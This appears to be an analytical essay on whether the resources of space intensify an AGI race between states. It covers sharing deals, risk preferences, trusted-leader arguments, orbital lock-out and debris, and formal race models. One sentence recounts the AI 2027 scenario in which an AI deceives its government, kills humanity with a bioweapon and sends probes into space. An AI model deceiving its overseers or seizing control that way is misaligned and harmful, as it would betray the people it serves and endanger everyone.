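A government that expects its rival to be able to disarm it within a few years has reason enough to race or strike first, whatever it expects to happen in space. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn of a race between states that expect the first to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. That expectation can drive a race on its own, so an agreement to divide up the Solar System would leave the race largely unchanged.

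The prize in space could still make racers accept more danger, since it makes winning worth more. But on this view the prize doesn't cause the race, and anyone who wants to stop the race should focus on what the winner could do on Earth.

This conclusion depends on somebody winning on Earth, which may not happen. In 38–61% of Sytsma's simulations, no one had a 100-fold advantage after 20 years. If the world economy doubled its energy use every year, it would use up the remaining room for growth on Earth in 10 to 13 years. Two rivals could therefore reach the limits of growth on Earth while they were still fairly evenly matched, and whoever got to space first could then pull ahead. A government that expects this has a reason to care about space that is separate from the contest on Earth.

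Stone's suggestion that a country behind on Earth could overtake the leader in space is most plausible if different countries lead in different technologies. Davidson and MacAskill discussed whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrialise. China is well placed to industrialise quickly. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than all other countries combined. The United States could fall behind in factories and still have most of the world's rockets. But a laggard's launch sites and mission control would be on Earth, where a sufficiently strong leader could destroy them, so the laggard could overtake in space only while the leader was too weak or too cautious to stop it.

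The best reason to think space matters is still MacAskill and Moorhouse's worry that seizing resources there could make a temporary lead permanent. Davidson points out that this could happen even without a special first-mover advantage in space. If a country takes 90% of the Solar System's resources while it has 90% of world output, others can later copy all its technology and still have only the remaining 10% of resources to use it on.

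This would make second place much worse for anyone who expects leads on Earth to fade, as many have before. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay accompanying Sytsma's report, gives the examples of Britain's monopoly on machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors, both of which rivals wore down. A government that expects AI to follow the same pattern could let a rival take the lead and plan to catch up later. Waiting becomes far more dangerous if the government also expects the rival to claim the Solar System before it can catch up. The space prize therefore adds the most incentive to race for people who doubt that anyone will win outright on Earth, and the least for people who already think the first AGI project will rule the world.

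## The view that a prize this large makes sharing more attractive than racing

A government that doubts it can win outright could offer its rivals a deal that guarantees everyone part of what lies beyond Earth, instead of racing. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn of an all-out race for space, but they also think the prize is so large that such a deal would be better even for the leader, as long as the rivals make it in time and can trust one another to keep it.

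### A sure share or a chance at everything

In their Forethought paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a sure 80% of a vast total with an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. The average share is the same, but they think a leading country should much prefer the sure 80%, because that would already make it so rich that the last fifth would add little. They suggest that the leader could promise its rivals a share of power and wealth in return for their accepting its lead. The leader could then go slowly through the most dangerous period.

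The weaker side faces a similar choice. Suppose it has a 20% chance of winning the race and taking everything, and its rival offers it a guaranteed fifth instead. Which is better depends on how much it values additional resources. If its preferences are linear, twice the resources are twice as good, however much it already has. If it has diminishing returns, each additional unit matters less than the one before. A simple way to represent diminishing returns is to value a share at its square root, so a fifth of the prize is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, when the whole is worth 1.

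| Preferences | A sure fifth | A 20% chance of everything | The same gamble, if racing has a 10% chance of destroying the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns (square root) | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Linear | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

For the actor with diminishing returns, the guaranteed fifth is more than twice as good as the gamble, and any guaranteed share above 4% would be better than gambling. The actor with linear preferences is indifferent if racing is safe, but prefers sharing if racing adds any chance of destroying the prize. Linear preferences alone therefore do not rule out the bargain.

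They do make it more fragile. If the race has a 10% chance of destroying everything, the underdog should insist on at least 18% of the prize and the favourite on at least 72%, which leaves 10% to bargain over. That 10% disappears if a deal would be just as dangerous as the race, perhaps because both sides would still be hurrying to build the same AI.

Most people are more cautious than the square root implies. Economists measure this caution with an index of relative risk aversion, which is 0 for linear preferences and 0.5 for the square root. MacAskill and Moorhouse note in a footnote that people's index is usually above 1, and that US guidelines for weighing costs and benefits used 1.4. (The government withdrew those guidelines in 2025.) Suppose an actor has an index of 1.4, the whole prize is a thousand times its present resources, and it keeps those resources if it loses. A guaranteed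 fifth of the prize would then be worth 94% as much to the actor as the whole prize. The actor would even choose a guaranteed 70% increase in its present resources over a 20% chance of multiplying them by a thousand.

That index describes how people feel about their own income. A cabinet or a company's board might not value galaxies the way a household values its salary, so the figure is at best a rough guide to how states would bargain.

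In another footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse give an argument that doesn't depend on attitudes to risk. If cooperation leads safely to abundance and competition doesn't, a small share of what cooperation produces may be larger than everything competition produces. Even a country with linear preferences that was certain to win should accept a fifth of an intact prize if fighting would ruin more than four fifths of it. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, humans lose everything. The American AI deceives the government that is using it to industrialise, kills everyone with a bioweapon and then sends self-copying probes into space.

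### How abundance changes the choice

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that humanity's "cosmic endowment" is so large that "there is plenty to go around". He was explaining why people choosing an AI's goals could accept some waste, but the same reasoning applies to rivals dividing up space if modest resources would satisfy them. *Superintelligence 25*, an online discussion of part of the book, replies that this holds for only some values. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible could keep creating people until the resources ran out, even if each person were content with little.

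Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, built a strategy on the idea that abundance reduces conflict. His 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* described futures that almost everyone would prefer to the present. The name comes from "Pareto improvement", the economic term for a change that leaves someone better off and nobody worse off. Drexler imagined a world where billionaires build starships and the poorest people have only orbital spacecraft.

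Drexler's model has two parties dividing a stock of resources, which they value on a logarithmic scale, so that every doubling is worth the same. Suppose each starts with half. If the total grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of it, the other is left with less than a third of what it had before. If the total grows a thousandfold and one takes 90%, the other is still 200 times richer than it was. Drexler argues that in the second case a party gains little by grabbing the larger share and risks a conflict in which it could lose far more.

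On a logarithmic scale, moving from 50% to 90% of the total is worth the same however large the total is, so abundance doesn't make the extra share less valuable. Drexler acknowledges this in a note to his later essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, but says that in practice most people would be much keener to go from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than from $100 million to $200 million.

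The argument also works without this appeal, because an actor that fails loses more when there is more to share. Suppose an actor can either accept half of the total or try to seize 90%, keeping only what it has today if it fails. The attempt is worth making if the chance of failure is below 59% when the total is about to grow by 50%, but that threshold falls to 8% when the total is about to grow a thousandfold.

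Decision-makers have to see the abundance coming before it can affect their behaviour. In 2018 Drexler thought no government could seriously discuss the prospect. He proposed preparing draft agreements in unofficial talks, so that they would be ready when AI gave "a hard shove" to existing policy. But a government that comes to believe in the prize gains a reason to race for it as well as a reason to share it. Publicity about the size of the prize could therefore do harm unless people also hear the case for a deal.

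### Trade between people who want different things

The arguments so far assume that rivals want the same resources. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), another essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse, considers groups with different values, each of which might get nearly everything it wants. Suppose most people want a flourishing civilisation of a familiar kind, while a minority are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach. The majority would then lose nothing it particularly wanted, and if there are about 10 billion reachable galaxies, the minority would give up one ten-billionth of the total.

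Groups might also value different places or kinds of planet. Some might want their share soon, while others would be happy to wait. Two groups could even use the same resources. If one cares about bliss and the other about wisdom, they could create a society of people who are both blissful and wise.

Actors might divide the three prizes through this kind of trade. A government that wants safety and wealth for its citizens could be content with a secure part of the Solar System, while an actor with linear preferences mainly wants the galaxies. The actor seeking the galaxies would need the Sun's energy to launch its probes, but perhaps not for long if they were light.

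MacAskill and Moorhouse are much less hopeful about sharing between two groups that both have linear preferences and want all the galaxies for different purposes. Each would probably see little value in what the other built. Having similar values might not help, since two people who want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

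Abundance could make this problem worse. As people grow richer and satisfy their ordinary wants, they spend more on the wants that fade most slowly. Those wants might be generous, but a person could also want thousands of copies of themselves, shrines in their own image or galaxies to collect. Wealth doesn't reliably make people generous today, either. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6% of what their $16 trillion in wealth would earn at a 5% return.

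They conclude from this that the timing of a negotiation matters. Many people negotiating now might settle for goods that would soon satisfy them. Once people have those goods, they will bargain only for more of the things they can never get enough of. An actor with diminishing returns today may therefore behave more like one with linear preferences after the industrial explosion.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

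A more familiar reason to negotiate early is that neither side yet knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the philosopher John Rawls's phrase "veil of ignorance", meaning a choice people make without knowing which position they will occupy, to the race for superintelligence. The United States and China could agree that whoever wins will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both have reason to accept this while either might lose, but a country that has already won has no reason to offer anything.

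The same holds within a country. Almost every American might now support rules to stop a small group from taking over the government, but the people best placed to take over will resist those rules once they know they are in that position.

In the square-root example, an actor with probability p of winning everything will accept any guaranteed share above p², so the range of deals both sides would accept shrinks as one side pulls ahead.

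| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite will accept | Least the underdog will accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 98.01% | 0.01% | 1.98% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A deal remains possible until the result is certain, but a late deal will be much less generous to the underdog. When the favourite's chance of winning is 95%, the underdog can hope for less than 10% of the prize. Even that share of the Solar System would be far more than any country has now, so an underdog that cares about how much it gets in absolute terms would do well to accept.

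If preferences were linear and the race were safe, every entry in the last column would be zero. With linear preferences, the only reason to make a deal would be the danger of racing, which would end when the race did.

Bostrom's view, as summarised in *Superintelligence 28*, another part of the online discussion, is that collaboration should begin while nobody knows who will benefit most, but that few people regard the project as important at that stage. Governments therefore have to negotiate after they start taking the prize seriously and before the winner is obvious. That period could be very short. If one company's AI suddenly started doing most of its own research, governments might realise at the same time that the prize was real and who was likely to get it.

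The contest for space might keep the result uncertain for longer, so a country that led in AI but not in factories or rockets would have reason to agree to share as insurance against losing.

### What waiting costs

Negotiations take time, and distant galaxies are moving out of reach because the universe is expanding. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), calculated that something leaving Earth today at the speed of light could reach about 20 billion galaxies, and that each year's delay puts about three of them permanently beyond reach. That is only about one part in five billion of the total.

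| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |

These proportions are nearly the same for slower spacecraft, down to 2% of the speed of light. Ord concludes that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success, the speed of the spacecraft or the quality of what people built by even one part in five billion. He had already rejected "a grand strategy of haste" in *The Precipice* (2020) for the same reason. Within the Solar System, a year's delay would lose a similarly small proportion, since the Sun should shine for roughly another five billion years.

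A prize this large makes sharing more attractive than racing only if everyone waits. If two evenly matched rivals both pause for a year, each loses about one part in five billion of its share. If only one pauses, and industry in space doubles every year, its share falls from a half to a third, a loss more than a billion times as large. Almost all the pressure to hurry therefore comes from what the other side might do, rather than from the physics.

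On Ord's figures, a ten-year delay would lose about 30 galaxies out of 20 billion. That would do little to reassure a 70-year-old ruler who wants to enjoy the prize personally, since ten years could be most of the life that remains. But slowing down needn't mean giving up the benefits of AI. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a later scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Even with the delay, only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s.

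### What could prevent a bargain

A larger prize doesn't make sharing more attractive to an actor who mainly wants to be first. If being ahead is worth 1 and being behind is worth 0, a guaranteed fifth of the prize is worth nothing to the underdog, while a 20% chance of winning is worth 0.20. The underdog would therefore refuse an 80/20 split that the favourite would gladly accept. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of someone who wants more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has.

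Drexler concedes in his essay that the desire for status limits how far abundance can align people's goals, and that the desire for power over others is a more serious problem. Abundance can partly satisfy the desire for status, because the rich can stay far ahead while everyone lives well, but it can't give two governments power over each other at the same time.

States also have a practical reason to care about rank, since a much richer neighbour may be able to conquer them. Drexler believes that good enough defences would keep a small share safe beside a large one, though he leaves the detailed case for elsewhere. His claim is more doubtful in the Solar System than between stars, since the owner of four fifths of the industry might be able to take the remaining fifth. An underdog that expects this should not treat its fifth as guaranteed.

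The worked example treats whatever the rival gets as neutral. An actor might instead think the rival would fill its share with oppression or suffering, and that an empty galaxy would be better. Suppose the underdog considers each unit the rival holds half as bad as a unit of its own is good. A deal that gives the underdog a fifth is then worth 0.2 − (0.5 × 0.8), or −0.20, to it. With linear preferences, a safe race has the same expected value, because the rival's expected share is four fifths either way.

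A dangerous race now looks better than sharing, because a 10% chance that nobody gets anything raises the race's value from −0.20 to −0.18. The risk of destruction, which previously made sharing attractive, is now a reason to race. This is true for an actor with a 20% chance of winning if it thinks a unit in the rival's hands is more than a quarter as bad as a unit of its own is good. An actor with an 80% chance would have to think it was more than four times as bad. Hostility is therefore most dangerous in the side that expects to lose. However, the calculation assigns destruction a value of zero, and few governments would be indifferent to the deaths of their own people.

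Sharing with someone hostile also gives them the means to make threats. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of Alice, who threatens to mistreat animals because Bob cares about them, and so gets resources from him that she uses for things he doesn't value. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied threats in depth, but they think that spending even a small fraction of resources on carrying them out could destroy much of the future's value. A deal that divided up space without preventing extortion might be worse for some actors than no deal.

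Rivals may fail to agree on a split if they overrate their chances of winning, because their estimates can then add up to more than 100%. If two rivals with square-root preferences each think they have an 80% chance, each will demand at least 64% of the prize, so no split will satisfy both. Diminishing returns allow for some overconfidence. Two evenly matched rivals with these preferences could each put their own chance at 70% and still agree on an equal split, because each would accept 49%. With linear preferences and a 10% chance that racing destroys the prize, they would fail to agree if both put their chances above about 56%.

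Secrecy makes such mistakes more likely. A government may know about its own companies' unreleased AI while seeing only what its rivals have made public. Better information could bring the estimates closer together, but one side could also learn that it is far ahead and become willing to offer less.

The calculations so far assume that the winner will hand over the promised share. This creates a commitment problem, because the winner would have to keep its promise when it no longer needed anyone's consent. For the underdog with square-root preferences, a promised fifth is better than racing only if the chance that the winner keeps its word is above about 45%. With linear preferences and a safe race, any doubt makes racing better.

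MacAskill and Moorhouse hope AI could eventually help enforce agreements. A contributor to the discussion of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* describes one possible arrangement, in which two rival AIs are limited to 25% and 50% of the resources in space. The rest goes to people and companies, who can buy the right to mine asteroids. The limits hold because a third superintelligence already rules Earth and has a robot police force to punish anyone who exceeds them. Governments negotiating today would have to reach an agreement before any such enforcer existed.

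## The view that a trusted leader should secure space first

Some strategists doubt that rivals would make or keep such an agreement. They argue that if one actor is likely to end up dominant anyway, it should be one that others have reason to trust, with a large enough lead that it can be careful. Most of them have in mind the United States, alone or with other democracies.

The idea predates the current interest in AI. In *Astropolitik* (2002), which Stone and colleagues cite as a forerunner of their own work, the strategist Everett Dolman argued that controlling Earth orbit brings dominance on Earth. He wanted the United States to take that control because he expected a liberal democracy to use it more benignly than anyone else.

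### The case for a comfortable lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early case for an AI lead of this kind in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to bring a century of military progress in less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the US-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when a technological lead of 20 to 30 years won the ground war in 100 hours. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would also let its owner disable an enemy's nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not have. He also feared that a dictator with superintelligence could rule forever, because robot soldiers and police would never rebel.

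Aschenbrenner considered a close race the most dangerous kind. A country two years ahead could stop for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure it could control its AI and still be in front, but a country two months ahead would lose its lead if it did the same.

The earlier formula for dividing the Solar System between two rivals gives the loss in space from such a pause, assuming the whole delay in AI carries over to space.

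| Leader's head start | Time for space industry to double | Leader's final share without a pause | Leader's final share after a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 year | 80% | 74% |
| 2 months | 1 year | 53% | 44% |
| 2 years | 1 month | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 2 months | 1 month | 80% | 6% |

If industry doubles every month, Aschenbrenner is clearly right, because a leader with a long lead loses almost nothing by pausing, while one with a short lead loses nearly everything. If industry doubles every year, pausing loses the leader six percentage points with the long lead and about nine with the short one, so the longer lead saves only about three points. However, the leader with the short lead would also fall behind, which a government might mind more than losing nine points.

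A long lead allows the leader to be careful but doesn't require it. A government two years ahead could use the time to work on safety or to make its lead permanent.

Aschenbrenner thought hopes for a safety treaty were "fanciful", because any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also realise that falling a few months behind could leave it behind for good. He wanted the leader to enforce safety rules on everyone else and offer them benefits in return, as the United States had offered help with civilian nuclear power to countries that gave up the bomb. That precedent only partly fits, because the United States negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the Soviet Union, which by then had thousands of nuclear weapons. A leader with no equal would have much less reason to keep its promises.

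Aschenbrenner's argument is about power on Earth, but Bajraktari's *AI+ Space* calls for American leadership in space as well as AI. It summarises a summit held in December 2025 by the Special Competitive Studies Project, the Washington think tank he runs, for Space Force commanders, company founders and scientists. Bajraktari describes China as a rival with a comprehensive plan to dominate space, and wants a national forum to set a long-term American strategy. Later that month, President Trump signed an executive order called "Ensuring American Space Superiority".

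Bajraktari's reasons mostly concern orbit. He writes that a quarter of the American economy relies on space, as does every sector the government classes as critical infrastructure. Someone could accept all of this without expecting anyone to take the Solar System.

### America's lead in launch

According to PitchBook's *SpaceX Initiation Report* (2026), SpaceX made 170 orbital launch attempts in 2025, about 52% of the world's total, and 165 of them used its Falcon 9 rocket. Commonly quoted estimates put its share of the payload mass at around 90%.

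Starship could raise the American share of launch capacity to 99%, the figure Davidson discussed with Avi Parrack on the November Forethought podcast. A rough calculation makes this plausible. Moorhouse's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (Forethought, 2025) puts the payload launched worldwide in 2024 at about 2,000 tons and Starship's capacity at around 150 tons, so about 13 full Starship launches would match that year's total.

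- If everyone except SpaceX launches a tenth of the 2024 total, they launch 200 tons a year.
- If Starship flies as often as Falcon 9 did in 2025, it can launch 165 × 150, or 24,750 tons.
- SpaceX's share is then 24,750/24,950, or 99.2%.

This assumes that the others launch no more than they do now. If they launched ten times as much, SpaceX's share would be about 93%. Starship also has to become a routine, reusable rocket first. However, SpaceX has now caught a returning upper stage, which Aviation Week's *The Space Launch Bottleneck* (2026) calls momentous.

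Cheap launch could help with AI directly by making it practical to put data centres in orbit, which Parrack and Davidson discussed in an earlier Forethought episode, *Will we put data centers in space*. Sunlight is stronger and nearly constant there, but the idea depends on Starship cutting launch costs to about $100 per kilogram or less. SpaceX, itself an AI company, would be well placed to build orbital data centres.

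In November Parrack and Davidson also asked whether American strength in space could compensate if China industrialised faster on Earth. The first mover would hold scarce orbits and material already in space, and would have better space robots and more chances to learn from its mistakes.

Suppose the United States and China each devote a year's launches to self-copying machinery, and the United States can launch 99 times as much, a head start of about 6.6 doublings. If the American machines start at 25,000 tons and double every year, they need about 52 years to reach 10²³ kilograms, the approximate mass of Mercury used earlier. Chinese machines that doubled every nine months would catch up after about 20 years. Even if they took ten and a half months to double, they would catch up within the 52 years. An advantage in rockets therefore makes up for only slightly slower industrial growth, unless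 the country with the rockets also stops its rival from launching.

### Whether the leader could keep others out

Parrack and Davidson asked whether the United States could use its lead to "pull up the ladder", and how rivals might fight back. In a study of lock-outs, Parrack, Stone and Moorhouse suggest that rivals could launch too many rockets at once for the first mover's interceptors to stop, destroy the interceptors, or threaten war on Earth. They think there is about a 5% chance that lock-out gives the first mover a decisive strategic advantage, and about an 85% chance that growth in space gives it a big lead which a well-resourced rival could still close. They give the remaining 10% to the possibility that space reflects the balance of power on Earth.

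Supporters of a trusted leader can reasonably argue that a 5% chance of permanent domination by the wrong country is worth great effort to prevent. But the same estimate implies that the trusted leader would most likely have to share space with rivals, who might resent its attempt to shut them out.

The podcast also discussed whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. Interceptors that can destroy a rocket carrying satellites may also be able to destroy one carrying warheads, since both climb through the same region. A country that expects to lose its ability to retaliate would also expect to lose its best means of resisting a lock-out, so it would have a strong reason to act before the interceptor system was finished.

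Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it. This restraint seems likely in any given year, because destroying another nuclear power's rocket could start a war. But trusting the United States with this capability also means trusting its future governments. Stone and colleagues' higher cost estimates cover twenty years of operation, or five presidential terms. If each president had a 5% chance of using the system, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

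Moorhouse considered a cruder way to keep others out of space, in which a first mover leaves Earth and then fills the orbits behind it with debris. He estimates that debris would currently destroy about one launch in two million, because a rocket crosses the crowded region in around eight minutes. If the expected number of fatal collisions on the way up is C, a rocket's chance of getting through is e^(−C).

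Debris could also build up by accident through Kessler syndrome, in which collisions create fragments that cause further collisions. In a pessimistic scenario, Moorhouse puts C at 0.25, which means about 78% of rockets would still get through and each successful launch would cost about 28% more. A satellite that stayed in the same region would face about 100 fatal collisions a year on average. Kessler syndrome could therefore make the most useful orbits unusable without trapping anyone on Earth.

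Spreading debris deliberately would be more dangerous, because a rocket's chance of getting through falls exponentially as C rises. Under worst-case assumptions, Moorhouse found that an actor could make launches practically impossible and that money would not be the main obstacle. He expects the amount of debris actually needed to be perhaps 10 to 1,000 times larger, even before rivals add shielding to their rockets. His main estimates of the debris needed and its launch cost are also ten times too low because of an error in converting kilograms to tons.

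Other countries would also have time to respond. They would notice thousands of tons of debris being launched, and launch sites are hard to hide and easy to sabotage. Moorhouse points out that an actor strong enough to hold off the rest of the world during the launches could probably have taken over directly. Releasing the debris from a base on the Moon would make it harder for others to interfere, but steering it into low orbit would be difficult and could take months.

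Moorhouse began this research thinking that deliberately created space debris might matter a great deal to the long-term future. He ended it thinking that debris matters much less, though he still believes it gets too little attention. His study is a rough research note, but its errors and assumptions mostly exaggerate the danger, which makes its reassuring conclusion more credible. A leader that wanted to keep others out of space would therefore probably have to threaten their rockets openly rather than rely on debris.

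### Whether racing helps the likely winner

Building a comfortable lead usually means going faster than the other side. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is a mistake even for the country most likely to win. Its arguments concern national self-interest, but the paper says they also apply to people who want a particular country to win for everyone's sake.

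They begin with dangers that winning the race would not remove. Even if a country's AI did exactly what it was told, the country could face a preventive war, or a small group could misuse the AI to take power. People could also gradually hand control to AI systems because competition left them little choice. Solving these problems takes legislation, diplomacy and public debate, which AI can't speed up much.

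Racing also makes research on AI safety less useful. If it doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Tests that reveal a dangerous system do little good if the developer can't stop without losing the race.

Aschenbrenner could answer that this is why the leader needs a margin. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the leader could get one. AI might give dominance only to a country that is many generations ahead, and a rival that is falling behind can steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. An intelligence explosion might widen the gap, but it would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI.

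The prospect of a space grab weakens this part of their argument. A rival that steals an AI model catches up in AI, but it does not gain the asteroids the leader has already claimed. If the theft comes a few years too late, the lead could last.

They summarise their case by adjusting the payoffs in a simple game between two countries.

| | Both hold back | One races alone (racer / other) | Both race |
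|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 each | 4 / 0 | 2 each |
| With the added danger of a race | 3 each | 4 / 0 | 1 each |
| With doubts about dominance as well | 3 each | 3 / 0 | 1 each |

In the first two rows, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. In the last row, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But if the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. With these payoffs, a country that even slightly doubts its rival will hold back should race, provided its choice doesn't affect what the rival does.

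The case against racing therefore depends heavily on their claim that a country that races convinces its rival that it must race too. They also argue that neither the United States nor China was yet in a true race when they wrote in 2025. Suppose the rival is 90% likely to race if the first country does. With the payoffs in the last row, the first country should hold back if doing so would bring that chance below 60%. If a space prize raised the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 4, the threshold would drop only to about 57%, because a country that provokes its rival rarely gets to race alone. These thresholds are illustrations, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the payoffs to matter. They also expect cooperation to bring benefits of its own, which would strengthen the case for holding back.

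### How a defensive lead looks to a rival

As head of NASA, Bill Nelson said he feared that China would land people at the Moon's south pole first and tell everyone else to "stay out". The Otago Daily Times quoted him in *Race for the stars needs to have rules*. A Chinese official could say the same about the United States. Each country would try to land first to stop the other from claiming the place, and would see the other's landing as the start of a claim.

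The problem is worse for weapons. Interceptors that protect a country's cities from missiles would look much like those that keep a rival out of space. Stone and colleagues describe Golden Dome as similar in capability to their hard lock-out. A rival can count the satellites without knowing how a future president will use them.

Milder activities can cause the same alarm. In the RAND report *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain*, McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas warn that a satellite approaching another to inspect it could appear to be moving into position to attack. They also recall that the United States believed a Soviet anti-satellite weapon was ready for use before the Soviets did, and planned accordingly. They add that the advantage of moving first is often brief, because rivals copy the new capability or find cheaper ways to counter it.

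Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the leader wants to dominate it. If the leader would build interceptors whether it sought domination or safety, the rival learns nothing about the leader's motive from seeing them launched, and its estimate stays at 20%. But the leader could now do more harm if the rival's suspicion is right. By October 2026, Arms Control Wonk's *The Rapid Race in Space* (2026) had discussed news from the US Air Force secretary about American weapons in orbit.

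To reassure its rival, the leader would have to do something that a country seeking domination would probably refuse, such as accepting a limit on interceptors low enough that the rival could still reach space. If 90% of defensive leaders would accept the limit and only 10% of those seeking domination would, acceptance would lower the rival's estimate of the chance that the leader seeks domination from 20% to about 3%. But the leader would also give up much of its power to keep an untrustworthy rival out of space, which was the reason for wanting a trusted leader there first.

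## Whether a larger prize makes racers take more risk or strike first

People usually take bigger risks for bigger prizes, but a bigger prize also gives a racer more to lose if a disaster would destroy it. Which effect matters more depends on what the loser of the race would be left with and how much danger one racer could prevent by being careful. Formal models of AI races help separate these conditions. Most of these models are about cutting corners on safety, but a government that expects to fall behind permanently might also attack its rival while it still can.

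### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much later work extends. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

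Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call "enmity". A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. So e measures the winner-loser gap, which is the difference in value to a team between winning safely and losing safely, as a fraction of the difference between winning safely and a disaster. A team can have high enmity without hating anyone if it expects the winner to take everything the team cares about.

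If every team knows how capable the others are, the leader chooses its safety level, s, based on its lead over the second team, Δ. It sets s = Δ/e, or chooses full safety if Δ is larger than e. The second team could overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, and at this level the extra danger cancels out what it would gain by winning. A leader with a lead of 0.25 therefore runs a 75% risk of disaster if e = 1 and a 50% risk if e = 0.5.

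The table uses the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* with μ = 1, which means that a team gains as much by dropping all precautions as by going from the lowest capability to the highest.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
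| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity makes all of these races safer, and more teams make them more dangerous. Teams take the fewest risks when none of them knows even its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this situation in 2013, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Companies that publish benchmark scores now know much more, though not everything, about where they stand. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a newer model of a race with a shared danger, assumes that firms' internal capabilities become visible only after a deployment lag.

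### Why size alone changes nothing

Multiplying every payoff in this model by a billion would not change any team's behavior. A safe win would be worth a billion, a rival's safe win a billion times 1 − e, and a disaster still nothing, so the same gambles would be worth taking. The size of the cosmos can affect risk-taking only if it changes e, the winner-loser gap, or if a disaster would also destroy something whose value doesn't grow with the prize.

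Suppose a country's present wealth and security are worth 10, and a disaster would destroy them. If there is no disaster, the winner also gains a prize P, while the loser keeps only its 10. Enmity is then P/(10 + P), which is 0.09 for a prize of 1, 0.5 for a prize of 10 and 0.99 for a prize of 1,000. With two teams that know nothing about their capabilities and μ = 1, the risk of disaster is zero for prizes of 1 and 10, and almost 50% for a prize of 1,000.

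This calculation assumes that the loser gets nothing and that preferences are linear, so a prize a hundred times larger is a hundred times as good. If preferences are linear but the loser gets a fifth of the prize, enmity never rises above 0.75, however large the prize. If returns also diminish at the rate US guidelines once assumed, a fifth of a vast prize is worth nearly as much as the whole, so enmity is below about 0.06 and the two teams take no risk. A space prize therefore encourages recklessness most in actors that have nearly linear preferences and expect the loser to get nothing.

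### An illustrative race between two players

In this illustrative example, which is not a published model, two equally capable racers each choose a risk r that their AI would cause a disaster. A racer's chance of winning is 1/2 + k(own r − rival's r), where k measures how much speed a racer gains by being careless. Both racers face the risk chosen by the winner. A safe win is worth V, a safe loss is worth (1 − e)V, and a disaster is worth −D to each racer.

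In equilibrium, neither racer can do better by changing only its own risk. To find the equilibrium where both choose the same risk r, suppose one racer adds a small amount x to its risk.

- Its chance of winning rises by kx. Winning rather than losing is worth (1 − r)eV to it, because the disaster is equally likely either way. The benefit is kx(1 − r)eV.
- It wins half the time, and the extra risk then turns a gain of V into a loss of D. The cost is x(V + D)/2.
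- Setting the benefit equal to the cost gives r = 1 − (1 + D/V)/(2ke), or zero if this is negative.

With k = e = 1, the racers take no risk when D = V and a 25% risk when D is half of V. The risk approaches 50% as V grows. The table holds D and k at 1.

| Value of a safe win | Risk if e = 1 | Risk if e = 0.6 | Risk if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 45% | 8% | 0% |
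| 1,000 | 50% | 17% | 0% |

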